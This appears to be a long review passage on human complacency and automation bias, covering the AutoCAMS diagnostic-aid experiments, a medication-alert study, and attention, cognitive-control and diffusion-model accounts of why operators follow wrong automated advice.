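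The crash of a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 at Detroit in August 1987 illustrates the first charge. The crew took off without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, and 154 people died. The crew had not used the taxi checklist, which would have prompted them to confirm the setting, and the take-off warning system was not working. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to the crew's complacent reliance on automation, but "complacent" adds little to these facts except a judgement of the crew, and it does not explain why they missed the checklist.

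The second charge is circular reasoning. If an investigator infers complacency from a missed failure and then uses complacency to explain the miss, no observation could count against the explanation.

An example of the third comes from the railways. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes an inquiry by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch into accidents and near misses involving track workers. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 per cent of the cases since 2005. In one near miss in 2015, a team had walked back safely from a work site while trains were still running, and assumed after lunch that they could do so again. All of them agreed that complacency had played a part. No automated aid was involved, and the team's safe walk that morning is a more useful explanation than complacency.

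Critics also objected to the blame that the word implies. Moray and Inagaki, as quoted by Aerossurance, wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals when the real fault may lie in poor system design. Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker returned to a related theme in *The ironies of human factors* (2024), which traces the discipline's troubles to a widely shared view of people as components of a work system. The sampling standard arguably reflects the same view, since it treats an operator rather like a sensor with a required measuring rate. But the standard can also protect her, because if the looks it requires take more time than she has, whoever designed her job gave her an impossible task.

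Dekker and David Woods, another safety researcher, had made similar criticisms in 2002, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to both papers. They defended the related concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that each is supported by a large body of experiments. They also argued that the concepts can be falsified, because researchers can measure each one through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, separately from how well the person performs.

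Complacency is not one of the three constructs defended, and the defence applies to it only if researchers measure checking separately from error. An experimenter can state in advance how many displays a person must open, record which ones the person opens, and compare the two. If people who meet the standard follow wrong advice as often as people who fall short of it, complacency does not explain the errors. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers study characteristics of performance instead of inferred states of mind, and the behavioural definition largely meets that recommendation. Their criticism still applies when accident investigators diagnose complacency from the accident alone.

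In a 2012 paper that Aerossurance summarises, the consultant Gemma Innes-Jones suggested replacing the label "complacency" with two questions, whether the person perceived the risk and how much risk she was willing to accept. These correspond to terms in the calculation. An operator who believes that the aid's labels are wrong 1 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 5, will spend at most 0.9 units on a check. So will one who knows the true figure but values the loss at 20 units instead of 100. They behave identically, but the first needs better information about the aid, while the second needs a reason to take the error more seriously.

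### Complacency as a trait

If some people are more prone to complacency than others, a commander might want to keep them away from the display. Researchers call this tendency complacency potential. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built the best-known questionnaire for it in the early 1990s. According to Gawron's (2019) review of complacency research, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, the questionnaire has 20 statements that people rate on a five-point scale, and 139 undergraduates completed the original version. One statement is that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. Most of the items measure how favourably people view automation, which does not obviously predict whether they will neglect a radar display.

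The evidence that the scale predicts behaviour is thin. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, had 24 non-pilots steer and manage fuel by hand while catching any malfunctions that an automated monitoring system missed. Among those with high scores, complacency potential had a correlation of −0.42 with the share of failures detected, so people with higher scores tended to catch fewer. This accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. If half the participants counted as high scorers, the correlation rests on 12 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.20, which includes no relationship. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman called the relationship modest. The errors were also omission errors, not commission errors, because participants missed failures that the system had not reported.

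Gawron describes a later experiment with 40 undergraduates in which those who scored above the median on the questionnaire did worse at monitoring the automation. They also did worse at a manual tracking task, which is odd if complacency means moving attention from the automated task to the manual ones. The scores correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday slips such as failing to notice road signs (0.71), so the questionnaire may have measured a general tendency to inattention.

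Merritt and colleagues tested 12 of the old statements on 475 people online. The answers did not group as the original authors had proposed, and total scores had almost no correlation (−0.08) with how often people said they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. The researchers also wrote ten new statements. Those about monitoring, such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time", correlated more strongly with imagined monitoring (−0.38). This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because calling monitoring a waste of time is much the same answer as saying you would seldom do it.

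In the same survey, a general tendency to trust machines correlated at only −0.15 with intended monitoring, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. Merritt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who trusted an aid more monitored it less effectively, so trust probably has some influence. But Prinzel, summarising Victor Riley's work, reports that the decision to use automation also depends on self-confidence, workload and skill. Parasuraman and Riley concluded that such factors interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict.

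People can also be slow to change how they use an aid when it fails. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which undergraduates could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. The proportion who did so did not fall after the system had failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the system the whole time it was failing.

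## Whether people who check less make more commission errors

Questionnaires about complacency predict behaviour poorly, so a better test is to record what people check and then see who follows wrong advice. Most of this evidence comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his co-workers had engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft. In some of their experiments, students who checked less made more commission errors. But many students opened every reading they needed to check the advice, and still followed it when it was wrong.

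### The life-support task

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a life-support system that keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. It normally runs by itself. Occasionally a valve leaks, a sensor gives false readings or something else fails. A red alarm light comes on, and the student has to identify the fault and order the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the student controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the order was wrong, the light stays red and the manual work continues until the student finds the right repair.

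An aid called AFIRA displays a diagnosis with each alarm. Some versions also list the actions to take, or carry them out once the student confirms the diagnosis. The experimenters decide in advance which diagnoses will be wrong, and AFIRA does not learn. The students also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click as quickly as possible on an icon that appears once or twice a minute, supposedly to test the link with the spacecraft.

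Students can always find evidence against a wrong diagnosis by checking the tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last few minutes. Each of these is hidden until the student clicks on it, and then stays visible for ten seconds. A log of the clicks shows which readings each student opened between the alarm and the repair order.

The researchers compared these logs with a standard that *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) sets out in detail. For each fault, they worked out which readings a person needs to confirm or reject the diagnosis with certainty. Simple faults need two readings, and moderately complex ones need three or four. The hardest faults need two readings and two trial adjustments to the system, because two possible faults look alike until someone makes these adjustments. A student who opens three of the four readings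 needed scores 75 per cent.

This largely meets Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard that does not depend on whether an error follows. But the log shows only that a reading was on the screen, not that the student looked at it, and a reading opened just before the alarm does not count as a check. The students were well prepared. They spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and the researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and that they should check its diagnoses.

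### Less checking before the wrong diagnosis

The clearest link between checking and error comes from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They recruited 24 students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. The other 23 worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid diagnosed 11 of these correctly, gave no alarm for two, and misdiagnosed the last. For that fault, 74 per cent of the students ordered the repair the aid suggested.

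The researchers then looked back at the first nine faults, when every diagnosis had been right. Students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 49 per cent of the readings relevant to testing each diagnosis, and students who later rejected it had opened 89 per cent. The wrong diagnosis had not yet appeared, so the second group cannot have checked more because it looked odd. On the last fault, about 80 per cent of those who made the error had not checked enough, and the other 20 per cent had opened every reading they needed.

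Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found a similar pattern in a 24-person experiment published in the same year. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, five participants (21 per cent) followed a wrong diagnosis, and these people had tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without proper checks. Few people who checked everything made the error.

The gap between 21 and 74 per cent is too large to put down to chance, even with such small groups. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 7 to 42 per cent and 52 to 90 per cent. One group in the experiment with the lower rate had met wrong diagnoses in practice, which may have made its members more careful. But if the two groups were the same size and all five errors came from the other group, that group's rate would still be only 42 per cent. The gap may also arise because each participant faced only one critical wrong diagnosis, the same one throughout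 each experiment. Some wrong diagnoses are easier to spot than others, so the error rate may depend as much on the fault chosen as on the participants.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review is inconsistent about these rates. It gives a range of 20 to 50 per cent in one place, but elsewhere reports that 18 of 24 people made the error, which is 75 per cent. The original paper supports a figure close to the second, 74 per cent, which is 17 of the 23 people left after one student was excluded. (Eighteen of 24 would be right if the excluded student had also followed the aid.) The range of 20 to 50 per cent leaves this experiment out. *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey from the same laboratory, gives 20 to 75 per cent, which is the range to use.

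### Looking without taking in

The next experiment did not show the same link. The group apparently first presented it in 2008, and Manzey and colleagues reported it in full in 2012. Forty-two trained students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without any. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults over two hours and then got another one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault, so the wrong advice raised the error rate by about 36 percentage points.

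The aid was still worth having. Students who used it diagnosed almost all of the other 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for the unaided group. Over the two hours, aided students made roughly 0.4 mistakes each and unaided students made roughly 1.7.

The aided students were not obviously careless either. While the aid was right, they opened an average of 93.5 per cent of the needed readings, and this did not decline. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as learning to check efficiently. They skipped needed steps mainly where checking was most laborious. They completed 97.6 per cent of these steps for simple faults, but 91.1 per cent for the hardest ones. Students whose aid carried out the repair were the most likely to skip the trial adjustments.

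Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the needed readings as students who rejected it, and 11 of the 18 who followed it had opened all of them. But students who rejected it spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed it spent the same few seconds as usual.

The extra time may be a result of noticing the problem, so it doesn't show that slower reading prevents the error. A student who sees that a gas flow is far too low will naturally keep looking at it. The two groups had spent equally long on each reading in the preceding two hours, so the students who caught the mistake were not slower readers in general.

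In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested what 88 students had taken in. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what the critical ones had shown. Reichenbach and colleagues had reported the same experiment in 2010, so its participants should not be counted twice.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the needed readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The fifth knew about all the contradicting evidence but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

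If the aid had been right, the three students would have seen a normal nitrogen flow. Their mistake resembles the "phantom memory" of the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. Manzey and colleagues think the students looked at the reading without processing it, much as people can fail to notice an object in plain view while their attention is elsewhere.

That is plausible, but a memory test cannot establish it. A student might have seen the low flow, accepted the diagnosis anyway, and then remembered the flow that the diagnosis implied. The short delay makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The good recall of the other 77 is also a somewhat unfair comparison, because they had just found a contradiction, which is easy to remember.

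The four students who could not report the readings correctly fit neither weak nor strong automation bias, because they looked at the evidence but apparently did not know what it showed. Only one of the 11 clearly showed strong bias, which counts against the view that people usually make commission errors because they defer to the machine over what they can see.

The three experiments with detailed counts can be put side by side.

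| Experiment | People with the aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had skipped needed readings | Had opened all needed readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | about 14 | about 3 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Together they recorded 46 commission errors, about 27 after incomplete checking and 19 after complete checking. If these proportions held elsewhere, requiring everyone to open every needed reading would prevent at most about six in ten errors. It would probably prevent fewer, since some people required to look would also fail to take in what they saw.

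### Doctors in training and a drug reference

The task in the spacecraft experiments was not one that people do as a job, and the largest experiment produced only 11 errors. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell and colleagues, 2019) tested the same link with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed drugs for imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient had a list of three or eight drugs, one of which was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to prescribe all the others.

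Each student had correct alerts in some scenarios, wrong alerts in others, and no alerts in the rest. The wrong alerts flagged a harmless drug instead of the dangerous one. A student who then left out the harmless drug made a commission error. The system included a standard drug reference, and the researchers had told the students that the alerts could be wrong and that the reference should take priority.

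Students who did not open the reference page for the wrongly flagged drug were more likely to make the commission error of leaving it out. The correlation was about 0.4 for both short and long lists, which is moderately strong for a single yes-or-no behaviour. But 45.9 per cent of the students who did open the page still made the error, although the page contradicted the alert.

Time spent reading showed a similar pattern. When alerts were wrong, students who made commission errors spent 23.6 per cent of their time on the reference pages, compared with 29.7 per cent for students who made no errors. Lyell and colleagues conclude that checking is a matter of degree, and that a quick look at the right page is a weaker check than a careful reading. That seems right, but the caution about the spacecraft readings applies here too, because a student who finds something surprising on a page has a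 reason to stay on it.

The alerts also reduced checking overall. Students spent 34 per cent of their time on the reference without alerts, 26.6 per cent with wrong alerts and 18.2 per cent with correct ones. Such a system is meant to reduce checking to some extent, because a busy doctor cannot look up every drug. The reduction was harmful when the system wrongly flagged a different drug, because fewer students then opened the page for the dangerous one than when there were no alerts.

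One comparison suggests that the aid is not the only reason people look at information without taking it in. In the scenarios without alerts, 35 per cent of students failed to spot the dangerous drug despite having opened the page that would have identified it. With wrong alerts, the figure was 46 per cent. These are omission errors, so they cannot be applied directly to the 45.9 per cent above, but they show that a student can read a relevant page and miss the danger even without an alert. Drug references are long, and the student has to connect the text with a patient's allergies and other conditions. The spacecraft readings were much simpler, and nearly every unaided student interpreted them correctly, so the aid is a better explanation for the same failure there.

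A user who reads a language model's reasons attentively may feel that she has checked its answer, but those reasons are not independent evidence because they come from the same source. To measure verification, a researcher would have to record whether the user opened the patient's notes or the original documents, since time spent reading the model's explanation could just expose her further to its influence.

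### Whether less checking causes the errors

In all the comparisons so far, the participants decided for themselves how much to check. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking causes errors, and it would be odd if it never did, because a student who has not seen the contradicting evidence can avoid the error only by luck or prior knowledge. But it is unclear how much of the observed difference this explains. A medical student who already doubts an alert has more reason to open the reference and is also more likely to reject the alert. A student who understands the oxygen system well will find it easier both to check a diagnosis and to notice that it is wrong. In each case, students who check more would make fewer errors even if checking itself did little to prevent them.

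Bahner and colleagues found weak evidence against the idea that some students were better or more diligent all round. Students who made commission errors had not made more omission errors, and they had not looked at the system less often while no alarm was on. A generally careless student should have done worse on both. With only 23 people, though, the study could easily have missed a real connection. How much people check depends on their condition as well as their character. In a later experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, sleep-deprived people were more careful with the aid.

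The closest thing to a proper test is to vary people's experience at random and see whether both their checking and their errors change. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses during training and only told the others that the aid might fail. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned.

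Manzey and colleagues examined this more closely in the experiment with 88 students, whom they assigned to four groups of 22. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that served as the test.

| Earlier wrong diagnosis? | Errors after 5 correct diagnoses | Errors after 20 correct diagnoses |
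|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of the 44 students without the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had experienced it. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to seven people. Students made six errors after the short run of correct diagnoses and five after the long one, which is not a significant difference. This is a little surprising, but the long run lasted only two hours. An operator may work with the same aid for years, and a record of success that long might be expected to encourage people to stop checking.

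The early failure also made students check more. Among students who went on to see 20 correct diagnoses, those who had met the failure opened 97.4 per cent of the needed readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not. After the failure, students' trust in the aid fell sharply and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking just as thoroughly.

The early failure increased checking and reduced errors, but the checking figures come from the two groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, and those groups made almost the same number of errors, three and two. Most of the reduction in errors came from the other two groups. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that seeing a wrong diagnosis makes people less likely to follow the next one, but it does not show that this is because they open more readings. They may instead pay closer attention to the readings they open.

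A stronger experiment would control whether participants have to check. Half would see the needed readings automatically with each diagnosis, and the others would have to click for them as before. If the first group made far fewer errors, failure to open the readings would be an important cause. If it made nearly as many, the main problem would be how people use information already in front of them. The experiment would need many more people than the Berlin studies had, because each person can experience a first wrong diagnosis only once, and it changes how they treat the aid afterwards.

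### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

If commission errors and omission errors both came from a general habit of leaving things to the machine, then training that reduced one should also reduce the other. Bahner and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. During practice, half of the students encountered two faults for which the aid gave no alarm. The other half practised with an aid that worked perfectly and were only told that it could fail.

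Practice with missed alarms made students check more when nothing seemed to be wrong. They opened about 19 readings a minute in these periods, compared with about 14 for students who had only heard a warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18 per cent of the students with practice overlooked it, compared with 80 per cent of the others. The two groups did about equally well on the second missed fault, presumably because the others had learned from the first.

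None of this carried over to wrong diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings when the aid gave a diagnosis, and they made almost the same number of commission errors. The effect of practising with wrong diagnoses was also narrow. According to Bahner and colleagues, people who had this practice checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

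In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two ways a previously dependable aid can first fail. The aid gave some participants wrong advice and others no advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. They treat the effect of wrong advice as automation bias and the effect of missing advice as complacency.

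The same inattention could do more damage when advice is wrong than when it is missing, even though the labels suggest two separate causes. Someone who has stopped thinking for herself may notice that the advice is missing and start thinking again. If the advice is wrong, she already has an answer, and nothing prompts her to look for another. The training results are better evidence that the two errors differ, because the training changed one kind of checking but not the other.

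An air-defence crew could therefore become good at spotting attackers that its aid has failed to label, but remain just as willing to accept a false "hostile" label. Training in which the aid's only errors are missed attackers would not make the crew less willing to accept false labels, and the crew's better results might make this weakness harder to notice.

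## How attention and cognitive control can produce the error

Among the Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis, some had not looked at the evidence, some had looked without taking it in, and one had knowingly overruled it. In an operations room, all of them would have reported the airliner as hostile. But their errors came from different mental processes, which extra tasks and short deadlines may not affect equally.

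### Never looking at the evidence

In the early 2000s the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his co-workers proposed a model of where people look when several displays compete for their eyes. They called it SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form,

attraction of a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value,

where each term carries a weight for how strongly it influences the person.

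Salience is how much something stands out, as a red "hostile" label does. Effort is the work of getting to the information, such as turning the head or opening a menu. Expectancy is how often the person expects to find something new there, and value is how much the information matters to her tasks. In the air-defence example, value is the only one of the four that gives the operator a reason to check the second display. The display does not flash (low salience), takes fifteen seconds to read (high effort), and nearly always agrees with the label (low expectancy).

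An operator guided only by expectancy and value would check roughly as often as she should. Salience and effort can make her deviate from that rate, and a designer controls both. Similarly, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, models of monitoring and visual attention assume that people process information based on its relative expected value and the effort needed to reach it.

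In this model, extra tasks reduce checking because they add other places worth looking at. Suppose the second display has an attraction of 2, everything else in the room has a total attraction of 6, and the operator divides her looks in proportion to attraction. The second display then gets a quarter of her looks. If two new tasks add another 4, its share falls to a sixth, even though she trusts the aid no more than before.

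A deadline reduces the number of looks an operator can take. If each look has a one-in-six chance of going to the second display, she has a 97 per cent chance of reaching it within twenty looks and only a 42 per cent chance within three. But hurried people may divide their looks differently. An operator who knows that the civil code is the most useful information available might go straight to it and ignore everything else, in which case a deadline would do little harm.

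Wickens's group and others have compared SEEV with eye-movement records from flight and driving simulators, and it has predicted fairly well how people divide their looking time. Because those tests concerned only where people looked, using the model to explain commission errors means assuming that a look would have prevented the error. The Berlin experiments showed that people often make the error even when they have looked.

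### Looking without taking it in

Inattentional blindness is psychologists' term for the failure to notice something in plain view. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published the best-known demonstration in 1999. Viewers counted the passes between basketball players in a short film, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

In 1997, Jacqueline Duley and her co-workers tested whether people miss automation failures because they seldom look at the gauges that the automation monitors. In the flight simulation that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had used, people steered by hand while an automated system monitored engine gauges off to one side, and they often missed the system's failures. Duley's group laid the gauges over the steering display, so that anyone steering had them in view, but people still missed failures.

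The result suggests that putting the evidence in a better position would not solve the problem. It is weaker evidence that people looked straight at the gauges without seeing what they showed. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, so a gauge can lie within the steering display and still be too far from the point of gaze to read. The missed failures were also omission errors. The Berlin recall test provides more direct evidence about commission errors, but it covered only a handful of people.

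If the error arises this way, load should matter a great deal. A second task that needs thought can take attention away from a reading while the eyes are still on it, so an overloaded operator's log could show that she checked every reading and still made the wrong decision. Time pressure should matter less, as long as she has time to look. A very short look yields less information, but someone with one urgent task may concentrate on it better than someone with three that aren't urgent.

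The kind of load matters too. Nilli Lavie, a psychologist at University College London, has argued since the 1990s that perception has a limited capacity, which people fill whether they want to or not. A visually demanding task uses most of that capacity, so things outside the task go unprocessed. When the task is visually easy, the spare capacity goes to whatever else is in view. On a crowded radar screen, an operator may therefore fail to process the civil code if she isn't treating it as part of her task. But the crowding could equally keep her from processing a label she had decided to ignore.

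### Seeing the evidence and following the aid anyway

An operator who reads and understands the civil code but still reports the track as hostile may believe that the aid is more accurate than she is, in which case more time would not change her mind. Or she may intend to weigh the code properly but fail to suppress the answer the label has already suggested. This second case is a failure of cognitive control, the mental processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal and restrain wrong responses that come readily. Load and time pressure should both make such failures more common.

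The second part of Lavie's theory is that control depends on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, so filling that store should make distractions harder to ignore. In 2001 Jan de Fockert, Lavie and two co-workers asked volunteers to classify written names as those of politicians or pop stars while ignoring a face behind each name. The face sometimes belonged to someone from the other category. Volunteers also had to remember a string of digits, which was either in counting order or in a new order each time. The faces slowed their answers more when the digits were harder to remember.

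Two kinds of load can have opposite effects on distraction. A cluttered screen can make a distracting item easier to ignore, while holding many call signs and bearings in memory can make it harder. In a study of automation, "cognitive load" may mean either kind or a mixture of both.

A wrong "hostile" label is only loosely comparable to the face behind the name. The volunteers were trying to ignore faces they knew were useless, whereas the operator is supposed to use the label, which she knows is usually informative. She has to discount it only on the few occasions when other evidence is stronger, and the experiment with faces did not test that kind of selective discounting.

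Todd Braver, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, distinguishes proactive from reactive control. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes proactive control as working before a critical event and reactive control as working just as the event occurs. An operator uses proactive control if she keeps in mind throughout her shift that she must read the code before she accepts a label. She uses reactive control if she starts to accept the label, notices that the aircraft is climbing along an air route and stops herself.

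Proactive control requires holding a rule in working memory, so cognitive load should weaken it first and leave the operator dependent on reactive control. Reactive control needs a prompt, which has to come from the contradicting evidence because a wrong label looks exactly like a correct one. It also takes time, so under a short deadline the operator may press the button before she can correct her response.

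Whether people bother to exert control at all is the subject of a theory that Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published in 2013. They proposed that the brain estimates

expected value of control = sum of (chance of each outcome × its value) − cost of the effort,

and chooses the kind and amount of control with the highest value. The main difference from the earlier calculation of what a check is worth is that concentration itself has a cost here, even if nothing else is waiting.

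Suppose that weighing the code properly raises the operator's chance of a right decision from 0.90 to 0.98, and that a right decision is worth 50 units more than a wrong one. The effort is worthwhile if its burden is less than 4 units. If a deadline halves the improvement she could achieve, the limit falls to 2 units, and she may reasonably follow the label instead. Tiring extra tasks would have a similar effect by increasing the burden. Higher stakes would counteract both effects by making a right decision worth more, so a bored student and an officer who might shoot down an airliner should not respond to pressure in the same way.

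Lavie, Braver and Shenhav's group based these theories on laboratory tasks and brain recordings, without automated aids. Researchers have since been able to partly test Braver's distinction with an aid, because they can estimate some forms of control from the speed and accuracy of people's decisions. Applying the other two theories to wrong advice is an extrapolation.

### A decision as an accumulation of evidence

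Psychologists often model a quick choice between two answers as a gradual accumulation of evidence. In one common version, the diffusion model, a running total of evidence moves between two boundaries, one for "hostile" and one for "harmless", and the first boundary it reaches determines the decision. On average the total drifts towards the right answer, but random noise pushes it back and forth. Boundaries that are farther apart represent more caution, because the person needs more evidence and takes longer to decide.

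Suppose that the aircraft is an airliner, the drift towards "harmless" is 1, the noise also has a size of 1, and the boundaries are 2 apart. With unit noise, the chance of an error is

(e^(−2vz) − e^(−2va)) / (1 − e^(−2va)),

where v is the drift, a is the distance between the boundaries and z is the distance from the starting point to the wrong boundary. An operator without advice starts in the middle, so z is 1 and she makes an error 12 per cent of the time. Now let a wrong "hostile" label shift her starting point to 30 per cent of the distance from the wrong boundary. Then z is 0.6 and she makes an error 29 per cent of the time.

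Under time pressure, people bring the boundaries closer together. If the operator halves the distance between them, her average decision time without advice falls by about 70 per cent. Her error rate is then 27 per cent without advice and 48 per cent with wrong advice.

Time pressure raises her error rate after wrong advice by 19 percentage points, but it also raises her error rate without any aid by 15. Wrong advice adds 17 points when she has plenty of time and 21 when she is hurried, so only about 4 of the 19 points come from greater susceptibility to the aid.

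Even those 4 points depend on the assumption that the starting point stayed at 30 per cent of the distance between the boundaries when they moved closer together. This shrank the head start given to "hostile" from 0.4 to 0.2. If hostile and harmless aircraft are equally common, a head start of 0.4 is ideal for an aid that is right 69 per cent of the time, and 0.2 for one that is right 60 per cent of the time. The hurried operator was in effect treating the aid as less reliable. If she had still considered it as reliable as before, she would have kept the head start of 0.4, and the wrong label would have misled her far more often.

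Advice might also work by weakening the evidence against it. A drift of 0.45 instead of 1, with a neutral start, gives the same 29 per cent error rate when she has plenty of time. The three versions then diverge.

| Effect of the wrong advice | Errors with plenty of time | Errors when hurried | Added by advice with plenty of time | Added by advice when hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 12% | 27% | – | – |
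| Start at 30% of the distance | 29% | 48% | 17 points | 21 points |
| Head start fixed at 0.4 | 29% | 79% | 17 points | 52 points |
| Drift reduced to 0.45 | 29% | 39% | 17 points | 12 points |

Time pressure can therefore make people less susceptible to wrong advice, slightly more susceptible or much more susceptible, depending on how the advice enters the decision. In all three cases, operators make more errors in total when they hurry, so researchers cannot distinguish the cases by a rise in the raw error rate.

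Keeping the full head start may be reasonable for the operator. Suppose that the aid is right 90 per cent of the time and that correct labels give the same head start to the right answer. When hurried, she is wrong in 11 per cent of all decisions if she keeps the full head start, 16 per cent if it shrinks and 27 per cent without the aid. The head start that leads to her commission errors also produces many more correct decisions. People may even rely on an aid too little. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a 2022 preprint, describes earlier research suggesting that they shift their criterion towards the aid's diagnosis, but by less than would be best.

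### What advice does to the evidence

Researchers need many decisions from each person, with exact response times, to find out which version is closest to the truth. For *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues collected 2,400 decisions from each of 24 people, mostly young adults. Pairs of aircraft flew towards an intersection on a simulated air traffic control display, and participants had up to eight seconds to judge whether they would pass too close to each other. In half of the blocks, an aid scripted to be right 90 per cent of the time printed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beside each aircraft.

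People were right in 89 per cent of cases without the aid, 94 per cent when its advice was correct and 73 per cent when its advice was wrong. Across all cases, the aid still raised accuracy slightly, to about 92 per cent. The people who gained most from its correct advice also tended to lose most from its wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79).

Strickland and Heathcote's group then fitted a model in which evidence for "conflict" and "non-conflict" accumulates separately, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer. Advice could make evidence accumulate faster for the recommended answer (excitation) or more slowly for the other (inhibition). They found some excitation, but inhibition was much larger and accounted for most of the harm from wrong advice.

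The difference matters because inhibition alone cannot produce a decision. If the aid only inhibits "non-conflict", information about the aircraft themselves must still bring "conflict" to its threshold. The person still decides, and still processes the evidence against the aid, but that evidence counts for less. This does not fit neatly into either failing to process the evidence or overruling it.

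A reviewer suggested that people might read the advice first and take a single step towards the recommended answer before considering the aircraft. This is the head start described in the worked example, and the data did not support it. The response times are also evidence against it. A head start should make people quicker when the advice is right, but they took 2.08 seconds with correct advice and 2.03 seconds without any. When the advice was wrong, those who still answered correctly took 2.48 seconds, about half a second longer than without the aid.

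The result is closest to the bottom row of the table, where hurrying raises errors but reduces the part added by the advice. It would be rash to rely on that prediction, because the experiment did not vary time pressure and a race between two accumulators differs from a single total between two boundaries. Participants also lost nine times as much by accepting wrong advice as by rejecting correct advice. They did not know the exact figure, but the instructions warned them that the loss would be substantially greater, which gave them a good reason to treat the aid's output only as advice. All the information they needed was in front of them, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who never look at it.

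Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used the same kind of task with aids that were right either 75 or 95 per cent of the time. People treated the 75 per cent aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95 per cent aid, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, so the advice itself pushed them towards an answer and could act more like a trigger. The more reliable aid affected choices and response times more, and people who trusted their aid more drew evidence from it more directly.

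This is a plausible way for time pressure to cause commission errors. If advice itself counts as evidence, a person who lowers her decision threshold to save time needs less evidence from other sources, and at some point the advice alone could be enough. The risk would be greatest with the best aids, which people also have the most reason to use. Nobody has shown this by varying the deadline in these experiments, so it remains a prediction.

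In a related experiment, participants judged conflicts as before but also had to press a different key whenever an aircraft had a particular call sign. Strickland and colleagues reanalysed the data in their 2026 guide and found that people raised their thresholds for the conflict decision when they had the extra task. This is a form of proactive control, and it gave them more time to notice the call signs. The aid's advice also had a weaker direct effect than it did without the extra task, whereas one would expect a stronger effect if busy people simply handed the decision over to the aid.

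This finding is tentative because the estimated pull was slightly positive without the extra task and slightly negative with it, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The remedy also required time, so an operator with a second task and a short deadline could not protect herself by waiting longer.

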